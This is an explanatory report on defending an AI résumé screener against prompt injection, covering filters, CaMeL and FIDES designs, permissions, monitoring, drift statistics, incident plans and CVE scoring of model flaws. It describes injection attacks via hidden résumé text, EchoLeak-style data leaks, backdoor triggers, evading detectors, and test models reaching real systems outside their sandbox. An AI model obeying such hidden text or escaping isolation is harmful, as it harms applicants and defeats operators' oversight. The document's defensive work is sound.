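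ETSI defines *guardrails* broadly, as predefined rules that limit a system's outputs and behaviour. Many products sold under that name are filters that use a second model to read the text and block anything that looks like an attack. Nasr and colleagues found that attackers who adapt to these filters can usually get past them. The filters also block legitimate text. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested the PIGuard filter with DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a recent model that already resisted more than 90% of a fixed set of attacks. The filter stopped the rest, but the share of ordinary tasks the system completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%.

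In recruitment, an honest applicant could lose an interview because of a false alarm. The firm should therefore send any blocked résumé, unscored, to a recruiter and not treat the alarm as a reason for rejection.

### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

Some developers accept that the model may be fooled and restrict what its mistakes can affect. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a two-model design that the programmer Simon Willison first proposed. A privileged model plans the work and uses tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model with no access to tools reads that text instead.

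A recruiter might ask the screener to invite every driver who has a licence and three years' experience. The privileged model writes the steps without seeing a résumé. The quarantined model then reads each résumé and records whether the applicant has a licence (yes or no) and their years of experience (0 to 50). Ordinary code compares these answers with the recruiter's conditions. The two fields allow only 2 × 51 = 102 possible answers, so text hidden in a résumé cannot use them to name another recipient or request a file. Hidden text can still make the model answer "yes, 50", but an applicant could get the same result by lying openly.

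Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a more flexible version called FIDES at Microsoft. FIDES labels each piece of data by its origin and carries the labels along as the system works. If trusted data has the label 0 and untrusted data has the label 1, then

label(conversation) = max(labels of everything in it).

When a résumé enters the conversation, FIDES changes the conversation's label from 0 to 1. Ordinary code then refuses actions that require a 0, such as sending email to an outside address. To keep the label at 0, FIDES can store the résumé in a variable. The planning model receives only the variable's name, and a quarantined model extracts the required facts in a fixed format.

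Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o with the policies on, it completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner. With the policies off, its added components reduced usefulness by 6.3% compared with the basic planner. Practical attacks still worked with the policies off, so the 6.3% figure does not measure how much usefulness a protected system loses.

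Another design, CaMeL, turns the user's request into a program before reading any untrusted data. Narisetty and colleagues cite its developers' finding that on AgentDojo it completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and used almost three times as many tokens. Garby and colleagues report a larger loss on the banking tasks, where switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its usefulness.

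Labels can also miss information that a program reveals by leaving a value unchanged. Suppose a flag starts as "rich" and the program changes it only when an account balance is low. If the flag stays the same, the balance must be high, although the program never copied the balance into the flag. Garby and colleagues wrote a small programming language that tracks such cases and used software to check their proof that it does. Their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks.

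These designs do much worse when a system can't plan its work in advance. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the system to change its plan after reading something. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, wrote 60 tasks that all do, such as an online purchase in which the shop asks for a code it has just sent by email. The tasks also contain helpful instructions from outsiders, which a system has to follow to succeed. The results with GPT-4o were:

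| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| Spotlighting (marks untrusted text) | 55% | 52% | 28% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| CaMeL (fixed program) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent (rules for each tool) | 7% | 6% | 2% |
| DRIFT (plan with later adjustments) | 30% | 27% | 1% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks, because its program had no steps for handling information discovered while it ran. Progent updates its rules during a task, but over long tasks it gradually blocked almost every useful tool.

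Li and colleagues chose somewhat older models because newer ones have probably seen this type of attack in training. They also told the systems not to ask users for confirmation, which a real system might do. The attacks came from a fixed template, so the last column is weak evidence of how a determined attacker would fare. Narisetty and colleagues adapted one attack to the Progent defence, and it succeeded no more often than the fixed attacks (2.6% compared with 4.2%). But this was a single hand-written attack on a small model, so a determined attacker might still do better.

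The screener should lose less usefulness than these figures suggest, because it follows the same steps for every résumé and can plan them in advance. The labels are a bigger concern, because if a recruiter copies a paragraph from a cover letter into her request, the system will treat the applicant's words as hers. None of these designs makes the score trustworthy, since a model still has to read the résumé.

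### Permissions for the screener, with and without email

No filter or design guarantees that a model will ignore hidden text, so standards also limit the damage if it doesn't. ETSI's provision 5.1.2-6 requires developers and deployers to give an AI system permissions on other systems only "as required for functionality" and to assess the risk of those permissions.

Suppose A is the set of actions that the system is able to take, and h(a) is the harm from action a. The worst single action an attacker can trigger has a harm of

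max h(a), over all a in A.

The firm can list the actions the system is permitted to take without knowing how persuasive the next hidden instruction will be, so permissions are easier to check than a model's resistance to attack. The harm from many small actions can add up, so the firm also needs to limit how many the system can take.

David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and another developer: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The table applies this rule to two versions of the screener, one that only scores and summarises and one that also sends interview invitations.

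| Resource | Scores and summaries only | With interview invitations |
|---|---|---|
| Current application | Read | Read |
| Other applications | None | None |
| Job description | Read | Read |
| Current applicant's score and summary | Write | Write |
| Employer's personnel database | None | None |
| Recruiters' calendar | None | Read free times only |
| Outgoing email | None | Propose a fixed invitation to the current applicant |
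| Incoming email | None | None |

The first version doesn't need to contact anyone, so the firm can block its network access except for the connections that deliver résumés and collect results. A successful injection can still distort one applicant's score and summary, but starting a new conversation for each résumé keeps the hidden text from affecting the next applicant.

For the second version, the easiest approach is to give the model a general email tool and let it choose the recipient, subject and text. If the model could also read other applications, a hidden instruction might get it to email them to a stranger. A safer tool accepts only a time slot. Ordinary code then inserts the time into a standard letter and takes the applicant's address from the application form. With 20 free slots, the model has 21 choices, including sending nothing.

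A list of approved recipients would be less useful here, because nearly every applicant is new. *aiAuthZ* (2026) measured a similar problem with payments. With a strict list of known payees, two recent models completed 80% of ordinary banking tasks instead of 100%, because the list blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new. Both models resisted every attack in this small test even without the list, so it did not reduce the number of successful attacks.

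Even the safer email tool breaks the rule about privileges, because applicants have no right to invite themselves to an interview. A recruiter should therefore approve each invitation. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests for approval cause fatigue, and a recruiter who has approved 200 invitations may stop reading them. Showing her the original résumé as well as the model's summary would help, because the applicant may have influenced the summary.

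Taken literally, the rule would also forbid the model from scoring résumés, because applicants aren't allowed to score themselves. The firm can't remove that privilege, because the product's purpose is to score résumés. It has to accept the risk or reduce the harm in another way, for example by having recruiters read the low-ranked applications too.

If the firm later lets the screener read replies so it can arrange another time, any reply could contain hidden instructions. The firm would then have to assess the screener's permissions again.

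### NIST's plans for agents

NIST describes AI agents as systems that make decisions and act with limited human supervision. A screener that decides whom to contact, follows up with referees and searches the personnel database clearly fits this description, while one that can only propose a fixed letter barely does.

NIST plans to cover agents in IR 8605D, the last volume of its overlay series. In January 2026, it intended to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. On 20 October 2026, the NIST project page still listed the single-agent and multi-agent use cases as proposed. The distinction matters for prompt injection because, in a multi-agent system, one agent's output can be another's input. If the screener passes a summary to a scheduling agent, that agent should trust the summary no more than the résumé it came from.

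A related NIST project gives some idea of what the overlay might contain. In October 2026, NIST staff and a co-author from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, published ten principles for managing agents' identities. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal, temporary and revocable access. Its permissions should also be separate from its decisions about what to attempt. NIST writes that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet every principle.

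### Isolation that somebody has to test

Permissions and network blocks protect other systems only if they work as intended. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had reached real systems outside the test environment. Both companies specialise in building these models, so a smaller firm shouldn't assume from design documents alone that its test environment is isolated.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed. The definition excludes actions caused by prompt injection, because an attacker instructed them. The same barriers are useful in both cases. A network block, for example, works the same way whatever caused the model to try to connect.

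The agencies wrote their ten voluntary practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though deployers may also use them. They recommend a strict list of permitted network destinations and routing all traffic through a monitored gateway. Operators should expect agents to frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes, and should test the barriers before relying on them. Before restarting any agents after an incident, operators should confirm that the network restrictions, monitoring and shutdown mechanisms work, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. In the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that NIST's AI safety playbook leaves victims "dangerously exposed".

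ETSI requires technical controls to keep development environments separate, but no provision in EN 304 223 specifically requires testing that separation. The screener's firm can run such a test in a few minutes. From inside the test environment, an engineer tries to reach a harmless outside server that the firm owns and then to send an email to one of the firm's outside addresses. Both attempts should fail. She should repeat them after every change to the network or the tools, and before any test that uses past applications. Those applications contain real email addresses, so if the isolation failed during a test of the invitation feature, people who applied years ago could receive invitations to interviews that don't exist.

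## What should be monitored once a model is in use?

Limiting the résumé screener's permissions reduces the damage a hidden instruction can do, but someone still has to notice the attempt and find out whether it changed a score. ETSI requires deployers to log system and user actions for security compliance, incident investigation and fixing vulnerabilities.

### What to record

Under control SI-04(02), on automated real-time monitoring, NIST describes tools that track all activity of a deployed model, as well as interactions with the data and algorithms used to train it. The tools should identify attempts at poisoning or evasion and alert staff according to thresholds that the organisation sets. NIST suggests no values for these thresholds. ETSI (2025) gives more practical examples in a guide to its standard, such as logging timestamps, session numbers and response times. For the screener,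 a useful log might hold:

| Record | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Reference number and hash of each file, time, account | Find earlier uses of a trick that somebody reports later |
| Outputs | Score, summary, response time | Spot sudden shifts and correct affected decisions |
| User actions | Sign-ins, searches, accepted or overruled rankings | Trace a stolen account |
| System actions | Files read, invitations proposed, attempts that a permission blocked | See what a fooled model tried to do |
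| Configuration changes | Model version, scoring prompt, thresholds, who changed them | Explain why the same résumé now scores differently |

Even this log may leave out the cause of a bad decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and model versions are insufficient where people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation or oversight. If a recruiter rejects an applicant, the log entry is the same whether she read the résumé or clicked through 200 rankings without looking. The firm could record whether she opened the file. Recording the time she spent on each page would provide more evidence, but would also put her under surveillance.

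### The AI Act's logging duty

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. activemind.legal's *Article 12* page lists three purposes for the records: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping deployers monitor its operation. The requirement applies to the screener from 2 December 2027.

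The Act is more specific about logs for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, lists the minimum contents of these logs, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. There is no such list for recruitment, so the screener's firm has to decide for itself what to log.

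CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft standard numbered prEN 18229-1, defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that doesn't happen. Including these missing changes is useful for security monitoring because an intruder who switches off logging creates no new entries, and the absence of an expected hourly entry may be the only sign of the intrusion.

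The draft covers less than a security team would want. CEN counts a threat to the AI system as a hazard only if the threat is itself a source of harm to people's health or fundamental rights. Copying the screener through queries harms no applicant, so a firm that logged only what the draft covers might have no record of the copying.

CEN submitted the draft for public enquiry in May 2026, and its catalogue forecasts publication on 30 May 2027, about six months before the duty starts. The draft relies on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which sets out common capabilities and an information model for logs, according to ISO's page *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that neither document was final. The CEN and CENELEC catalogue gives 14 June 2027 for the European version of the ISO standard, two weeks after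 the date for the standard that depends on it.

### Known patterns and unusual queries

The simplest detection method looks for known attacks, such as a particular phrase or white text on a white page. It raises few false alarms, and an analyst can see at once why an alert went off, but an attacker can avoid it by rewording the phrase. The method is more useful when the firm can also search text it has kept. If, in May, a careers forum publishes a phrase that raises scores, the firm can look for everyone who has used it since January.

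A second kind of monitoring tracks how people use the system. Forty nearly identical résumés from one account within an hour suggest that an agency is trying to find wording that the system favors. In its guide, ETSI recommends flagging repeated requests with unusual input patterns and sudden spikes in repetitive queries, which can be signs of an attempt to copy a model. NIST treats activity outside known parameters as a possible attack that should trigger notifications and incident response.

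Honest users also behave unusually. An applicant may upload three versions to fix typing errors, and an employer may send 5,000 résumés on a closing date, so it makes sense to compare each account's activity with its own history and with the calendar. An agency can also spread its 40 versions over 20 accounts. To detect this, the firm has to compare files across accounts using a fingerprint that stays similar after small edits, since an ordinary hash changes completely when one letter changes.

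### Measuring drift

The third kind of detection looks for drift. A common statistic is the *population stability index* (PSI), which compares how a set of values falls into bands now with how it did in a baseline period:

PSI = Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ) × ln(aᵢ ÷ bᵢ),

where bᵢ is the share in band i during the baseline period and aᵢ is the share now. The result is zero if nothing has changed. Suppose the screener's scores fall into three bands:

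| Score band | Baseline | This month | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |

The PSI is about 0.063. By a rule of thumb from credit scoring, a value below 0.1 is stable and a value above 0.25 is a major shift. The firm would therefore ignore this month's result, even though the share of applicants with a high score has risen by half.

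A fixed threshold also ignores the number of résumés. With k bands, n new résumés and a much larger baseline, chance alone produces a PSI of roughly

(k − 1) ÷ n.

For three bands, that is 0.05 with 40 résumés and 0.0002 with 10,000. A value of 0.063 is very weak evidence of a real change for a small employer but strong evidence for a large one. The firm would do better to set thresholds from each employer's past months.

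Drift statistics are poor at catching small attacks. If ten applicants out of 10,000 use hidden text to move from the low band to the high one, the PSI is about 0.000007, far below what chance produces. Drift statistics can also miss a change in which scores are correct. If, under a new law, an old class of licence no longer qualifies someone to drive a lorry, the résumés and scores may look the same as before, but some of the scores are now wrong. The firm would see this only in the hiring outcomes, months later.

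ETSI's guide leaves drift detection out of its chatbot example because the chatbot doesn't train on users' prompts. This is a weak reason. Keeping prompts out of training stops users from changing the weights, but the prompts can still become less like the examples the model learned from.

### Attack, honest change or silent update?

An alert about drift doesn't identify the cause. More high scores could mean that better drivers are applying, that an agency has found a phrase that raises scores, or that a supplier has changed the model without telling anyone. The supplier can change the model if the firm rents it over the internet, but not if the firm runs a copy of the weights on its own machines. The firm can likewise change the screener for an employer that uses it as an online service. ETSI requires developers to notify deployers of security updates, but only recommends that developers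 help deployers respond to other model changes, for example with *versioned* interfaces that let a customer choose which version it uses.

The most useful check is to score the same 500 saved applications every day. Scores for new applications vary from month to month because the applicants differ, but the saved applications stay the same, so a shift in their scores points to a change in the model or the settings around it. Some models give slightly different answers to the same input, and the firm can measure this variation by running the set several times on the first day.

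| Check | Honest change in applicants | Attack through résumés | Silent update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on saved applications | Stay the same | Stay the same | Usually change |
| Where the shift appears | Across many unrelated applicants | In one agency, account or phrase | For all users of that version at once |
| Explanation from outside | New vacancies, a new law | None that the employer can confirm | Release notes or the supplier's answer |

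None of these checks is conclusive. A legitimate change can also be concentrated, for instance when one hospital advertises for 300 nurses. Tampering with the scoring prompt changes the scores on the saved applications just as an update does, so the firm also has to compare the prompt and the hash of the weights with its approved versions. A backdoor in the latest update may leave those scores unchanged because none of the saved applications contains the trigger.

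### A million queries a day

Suppose the supplier of the language model serves a million queries a day, 100 of them malicious. Its detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless queries. It therefore raises

100 × 0.95 = 95 real alerts and 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false ones.

Of about 1,095 alerts a day, only about 9% are real. At five minutes each, checking them all takes about 91 hours, or a full day's work for 11 or 12 analysts. With so many false alerts, the analysts may well start closing them without reading them.

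Catching more attacks would barely raise the share of alerts that are real. Even if the detector caught all 100 attacks, only about 9% of its alerts would be real. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one false alarm per 10,500 harmless queries.

The same detector would be practical for the screener. If it received 10,000 résumés a day and one was malicious, the detector would raise about 11 alerts a day. The share of real alerts would still be 9%, but one person can check all 11 in an hour.

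The supplier can reduce its workload by counting alerts for each account. If 10,000 accounts each send 100 harmless queries in a day, only one or two of them will have at least three false alarms by chance. An account that sends 50 malicious queries will have about 47 alerts. This estimate assumes that false alarms occur at random, but a recruiter who hires security engineers may set off the detector every day. Counting alerts also doesn't help against an attacker who uploads a single résumé.

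Another option is to run a second check on whatever the first one flags. If it keeps 90% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones, about 86 real and 50 false alerts remain. This cuts the analysts' work by nearly nine-tenths but misses another nine or ten attacks. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) lists sifting alerts as a task AI could do for security teams. But if a language model reads the suspicious résumé to decide whether the alert is real, the hidden text may cause it to close the alert.

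### Looking inside the model

ETSI also recommends monitoring a system's internal states where this could help against threats or "enable future security analytics". Between reading a résumé and producing a score, a language model calculates many intermediate numbers, called *activations*. An engineer can collect these for résumés with and without hidden instructions and train a small classifier to tell them apart:

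alarm if v · h > t,

where h is a list of activations, v holds the classifier's own fitted numbers and t is a threshold. The hope is that a model that has begun to follow an applicant's instructions has different activations, even if its output looks normal.

Internal monitoring is easier for a simple model with named inputs. ETSI's guide gives the example of a fraud detector in which the importance of a customer's location suddenly drops, which could indicate drift or fraudsters who have adapted. For language models, the guide mentions hidden layers and attention weights (numbers that determine how much the model draws on each earlier token). It gives no normal ranges or detection rates, and it calls tracking attention weights an "advanced" type of monitoring. It also mentions inspecting the model's ordinary weights, but these don't change between queries, and a hash reveals tampering with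 them more easily.

A classifier trained on known attacks may miss a new one, and like any other detector, it can raise false alarms. Storing the activations is also difficult. If the screener's model has 32 layers and each produces 4,096 two-byte numbers per token, a résumé of 1,000 tokens generates about 260 megabytes of activations, and 10,000 résumés a day generate about 2.6 terabytes. The firm could keep only the classifier's results, but then it couldn't apply a better classifier to old cases. An employer that uses the screener online can't see the activations. For now, monitoring activations is best treated as an experiment alongside ordinary logs.

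### Incident plans

ETSI requires developers and deployers to create, test and maintain an incident management plan but doesn't specify who makes the decisions. If the firm hosts the screener, it can stop the service for everyone, while an employer can only stop using it. Each should name a person who may take that step without approval, and a deputy for nights and holidays.

The plan also needs a trigger for investigation. ETSI's guide describes a fraud detector for which a 20% spike in fraud signals starts an investigation. A percentage threshold like this suits only high volumes. If the screener normally gives 50 high scores a day, chance alone will raise the count by 20% or more on about one day in 11.

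Starting an investigation is cheap, but suspending the screener isn't. Let q be the chance that an alert is real, H the harm that a real attack would do during another day, and C the cost of a day's suspension. Suspending makes sense if

q × H > C.

With q at 9%, the harm would have to be more than about 11 times the cost. Two more alerts from the same account would raise q a lot. The firm can also lower C by suspending only part of the service, for example by turning off interview invitations, sending one agency's applications to recruiters unscored, or delaying rejections until someone has checked them.

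If the model is fully suspended, it needs a substitute. ETSI's guide suggests a backup model from another supplier or a simple rule-based mode. A backup model must be tested on résumés beforehand, and the phrase that manipulated the first model may also work on the second. A rule-based mode could list applications in order of arrival, which is slower for recruiters, but hidden text can't affect the order.

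Before anyone restarts the screener or restores an earlier version, the firm should preserve:

- the uploaded files as they arrived, because text extraction may remove the formatting that hid an instruction
- the scores, summaries and recruiters' decisions
- the hash of the weights, the scoring prompt and all settings
- the access logs, copied to a place that the screener's administrators can't change.

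The firm should also stop the automatic deletion of logs and keep recent hiring outcomes out of the model's next update. If a supplier hosts the model, the firm needs a contract that requires the supplier to preserve its records too. To test these measures, an engineer can submit an invented résumé with hidden text on a Friday evening, then measure how long the team takes to notice it and check whether the team can find every other file with the same text.

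The people harmed may need help, apart from any report to the authorities. ETSI recommends that developers and deployers support end-users and "affected entities" during and after an incident. It defines affected entities as those "not directly affected" by AI systems or the decisions based on them. An applicant whom the screener wrongly rejected is directly affected, so seems to belong to neither group. This is probably a drafting mistake, and a firm can avoid the problem by naming applicants in its plan.

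### Attacks that look like ordinary use

In conventional security, an intruder often leaves a trace that shouldn't exist, such as a sign-in from an unknown computer. A successful attack on the screener may leave only a résumé and a score of 95, like hundreds of others. The log records the score but not whether the applicant deserved it. A dormant backdoor is even harder to find because it leaves nothing in the log until someone uses the trigger, so a year without suspicious entries is no evidence that the model is free of backdoors.

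People can check some results without waiting for an alert. For a hiring system, ETSI suggests regularly reviewing a sample of the candidates that the AI flagged as unsuitable. This would help find wrongly rejected applicants. Reviewers also need to sample the high-scoring candidates, because an applicant who successfully used hidden text to raise their score would be among them.

Suppose ten of a month's 2,000 high scores are the result of hidden text. If recruiters reread 100 at random, the chance that they include at least one of the ten is

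1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40,

or 40%. For a 95% chance, they would have to reread about 520. They would also have to read the original file rather than the model's summary, and recognise that the score was too high.

### Logs and privacy

Logging the full text of every résumé would provide the best evidence of an attack, but it would also give the firm a second collection of applicants' personal details to protect. In its guide, ETSI advises against logging full prompts or responses unless the operator anonymises them or needs them for troubleshooting. This advice suits a customer-service chatbot better than the screener, where the attack may be a sentence in a résumé. A log with only times and session numbers can show who uploaded the file but not what was in it. Anonymising the text is also difficult, because a career history can identify someone even without a name.

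The employer usually has to keep the applications during recruitment, so the log can hold a reference number and a hash instead of another copy. An investigator can use the reference number to look up the file while it exists. When the employer deletes an application, it should also delete the hash, because the hash could still confirm that the person applied.

Deciding how long to keep the files is harder. ETSI's examples include one year for a chatbot's metadata and six months for the logs of an openly available model. CEN's draft instead requires files to be kept until people can identify the harm and its cause, if the harm is irreversible. A lost job offer might qualify as irreversible harm, and the applicant might learn the reason years later or never. Taken literally, this requirement could justify keeping logs almost indefinitely, which data protection law is meant to prevent. CEN's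 clauses on storage, retention, protection and privacy together take up less than a page.

One compromise is to keep the logs without résumé text for a year and the full files for a shorter period, encrypted under a key that two people must release together. An alert would extend the period for the files involved. But if the employer deletes files after 30 days and the forum's phrase comes to light in May, the firm can identify only the applicants who used it in late April and May, not those who used it in January or the people who lost interviews to them.

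## What counts as a vulnerability in a model, and who should be told?

If applicants can raise their scores on a résumé screener by adding a phrase from a careers forum, the flaw affects the firm that sells the screener and every employer that uses it. It may also affect other products built on the same language model. Software firms have a routine for reporting vulnerabilities to those affected, but it depends on someone being able to identify the faulty program, the affected versions and a fix.

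### The routine for ordinary software

Suppose the screener reads résumés with a PDF library, and a researcher finds that a specially built PDF can run commands on any computer that opens it with that library. In *coordinated disclosure*, she tells the library's maintainers privately and keeps quiet for an agreed time, often 90 days, while they reproduce the bug and write a fix. They then publish the fix and a description of the bug together, so users can update before many attackers know about it.

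The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, a voluntary international scheme, gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier containing a year and a serial number. More than 530 organisations can issue identifiers, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026). The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) give the organisation with the most appropriate scope, often the supplier, the first chance to assign one. If a vulnerability is already public and that organisation doesn't respond within 72 hours, the decision passes to others in the scheme.

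The bug usually also gets a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), based on how easily an attacker can use it and how much damage that would do. The screener firm's scanning software compares the firm's installed libraries with the published records and flags the old PDF library.

### What the AI standards take over

ETSI requires both developers and deployers to publish a "clear and accessible" vulnerability disclosure policy. An employer with fifty staff therefore needs one, though it could be a single page that directs reports about the screener to the firm. ETSI doesn't specify what the policy should contain, but the CVE Program lists common elements, including how to submit a report, how soon to expect an answer, how long the reporter should keep the vulnerability private, and whether there is a reward.

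ETSI also doesn't define "vulnerability", so the firm should state in its policy whether a trick that raises a résumé's score, such as hidden text, counts as one. Otherwise, the firm may tell someone who reports such a trick that the software is working as intended.

NIST covers vulnerability scanning under control RA-05. The general catalogue leaves the frequency open, while the draft overlay specifies scans at deployment, after "significant AI model or pipeline changes", and at intervals that the organisation bases on its risk assessment. NIST doesn't define "significant". It advises organisations to adapt their scanning tools to machine-learning libraries and model files.

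A scanner that compares version numbers can find only flaws that somebody has already recorded. It would catch the old PDF library after any pipeline change, but it would find nothing in a new set of weights unless people also published records of flaws in models.

### Four flaws compared

A useful record shows where a flaw is, which versions have it, how to reproduce it and how to fix it. The table shows which of these details can be given for four flaws that could affect the screener.

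| Flaw | Location | Affected version | Reproducible trigger | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in a machine-learning library | Particular lines of code | A range of release numbers | Yes, a crafted file | A new release |
| Prompt injection that leaks data | The route by which data leaves the product | A release, or a period for an online service | Often, but not on every attempt | Close the route; the model can still be fooled |
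| High scores for any résumé over ten pages | No identifiable place in the weights | One set of weights, identified by its hash | Yes, any long résumé | Retrain, or add a rule outside the model |
| Backdoor in a downloaded model | A known file, but no identifiable place in it | One hash, plus models fine-tuned from that file | Yes, for anyone who knows the trigger | A clean copy, if one exists |

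The Keras bug that let a supposedly safe model file run code can be handled like any other software vulnerability. It has an ordinary identifier, CVE-2025-1550, and users could fix it by installing a newer release.

Prompt injection counts as a vulnerability when a product holds something an attacker can use it to steal. For example, GitLab, which companies use to store code and track work, had a flaw that let an attacker extract the contents of a private work ticket. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page from Luxembourg's computer-incident centre, lists the affected releases as 16.0 up to but not including 17.6.5, and the early releases of 17.7 and 17.8. A customer can use this list to check whether its own installation is affected.

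EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email and documents. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and if Copilot later retrieved it while answering an employee's question, the instructions could make Copilot leak internal data. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, but the CVE identifier gave them a name to use when asking Microsoft whether anyone had taken their data.

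The ten-page résumé is harder to classify. Under the CVE Program's definition, a vulnerability must have a negative impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability. If an applicant adds eight blank pages to get an interview, the integrity of the score has arguably suffered. If another applicant has a long career, the same behaviour is an ordinary error. The input and output can be identical in both cases, so a record would have to explain how somebody could exploit the error and what they would gain.

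Publishing the details of the backdoor, as is usual for a vulnerability, could help attackers. If the firm publishes the trigger phrase, other users of the model can search their stored files for it, but applicants can also add it to their résumés. Publishing only the hash of the backdoored model file avoids this. However, fine-tuning produces a file with a different hash, so a firm that adapted the model would find the warning only if its bill of materials listed the original.

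### The CVE Program's position and its critics

The CVE Program doesn't exclude AI. Version 4.0 of its rules forbids organisations to use the type of technology as the sole basis for deciding whether to assign an identifier. Several other rules also matter for models:

- Organisations should assign identifiers whether or not a fix exists, so the difficulty of repairing a model is no reason to refuse.
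- A product that somebody has modified to be malicious, for instance with a backdoor, *may* count as a vulnerability.
- Getting past a detector should not count unless the product explicitly claims to detect that pattern. A trick that beats the screener's injection filter would therefore qualify more easily if the brochure promised to catch white text on a white page.
- Separate vulnerabilities should have separate identifiers if someone could fix each independently. If an organisation is unsure, it should assign only one.

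The last rule is hard to apply to weights. Programmers can often fix two bugs in a library separately, but retraining the screener to handle long résumés may also change how it treats nurses. It is hard to tell in advance whether two errors are independently fixable. Fine-tuned copies raise a similar problem. The rules give products one shared identifier if they share "vulnerable code", but a copy can inherit a backdoor even though most of its weights have changed.

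By May 2025, the CVE Program's AI working group had a draft guidance document and was arranging to define tags for AI-related records, according to meeting minutes (CVE Program, 2025). In October, the group reported that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2025). The board was still discussing whether to publish the guidance as a white paper or a blog post.

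NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues for a firmer boundary between models and the software around them. The chip company, which also publishes models and machine-learning software, compares a model to a database behind a badly written website. If the website passes on an attacker's query, the database answers as designed, and the bug is in the website. NVIDIA also blames the surrounding application when a model leaks training data or misreads an altered image. It argues that a CVE identifier should help users find and repair a particular model, and that "this model is open to prompt injection" is true of the whole class of models.

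The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a catalogue of types of flaw, separate from the CVE list of individual cases. It has included prompt injection as CWE-1427 since 2024, and the GitLab record refers to that entry.

NVIDIA's second argument is stronger than its first. Any model computes what its weights determine, so "performing as designed" would excuse a backdoored model too. Yet NVIDIA accepts that deliberate backdoors may deserve identifiers, because the poisoned weights are discrete and can be tracked. By that standard, the ten-page flaw might also qualify, because it belongs to one set of weights and an employer that knew about it could add a page limit.

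Security vendors have argued for wider coverage. Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* warns that if each researcher describes the same poisoning method differently, defenders will take longer to write detections and set repair deadlines. Zafran sells vulnerability-management tools, so it has an interest in a longer list, while model publishers have an interest in a shorter one. Maugeri's *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (2025) sorts records from 2021 to 2025 into flaws unrelated to AI, flaws in the AI supply chain and adversarial attacks on AI. The distinction matters because a high count of "AI vulnerabilities" could consist mostly of ordinary library bugs.

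AI is also adding to the CVE Program's work by finding bugs in ordinary software. Some participants at a July 2026 forum described a tenfold or greater increase in reports, many of them duplicates or false alarms, according to the CVE Program's (2026) notes. Cybersecurity Dive reports that GitHub alone has already published more than 7,000 CVE identifiers in 2026, which a GitHub employee believed to be an annual record.

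### Scores for attacks that sometimes work

Suppose hidden text can make a badly configured screener email another applicant's file to a stranger. In version 3.1 of CVSS, if the damage stays within the vulnerable system and affects only confidentiality, the score is

6.42 × C + 8.22 × V × A × P × U,

rounded up to one decimal place. Here C stands for the loss of confidentiality, V for the attacker's route, A for the complexity of the attack, P for the privileges needed and U for any action needed from a user. A serious leak gives C = 0.56. An attack over the internet that needs no account and no help from a user gives V, P and U their highest values, 0.85 each.

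The assessor then has to choose between two values for complexity. "Low" is 0.77 and gives a score of 7.5, while "high" is 0.44 and gives 5.9. The CVSS guide says "low" applies when the attacker can expect "repeatable success". A crafted PDF that succeeds every time fits that description. It is unclear which value fits an injection that works on 30% of attempts, and the formula has no input for a success rate.

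Complexity ratings vary in real cases. GCVE's *CWE 1427* shows that the GitLab leak was rated "high" for complexity, while Microsoft rated EchoLeak "low" and gave it 9.3 overall. The attacks may have differed in difficulty, but a customer can't tell from either rating how often the attack worked.

The number of attempts an attacker can make also matters, and a single complexity rating can't account for it. An injection that works 2% of the time is a small risk from an applicant who uploads one résumé, but someone who can make 200 independent attempts will almost certainly succeed.

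A single complexity rating can't describe both attackers.

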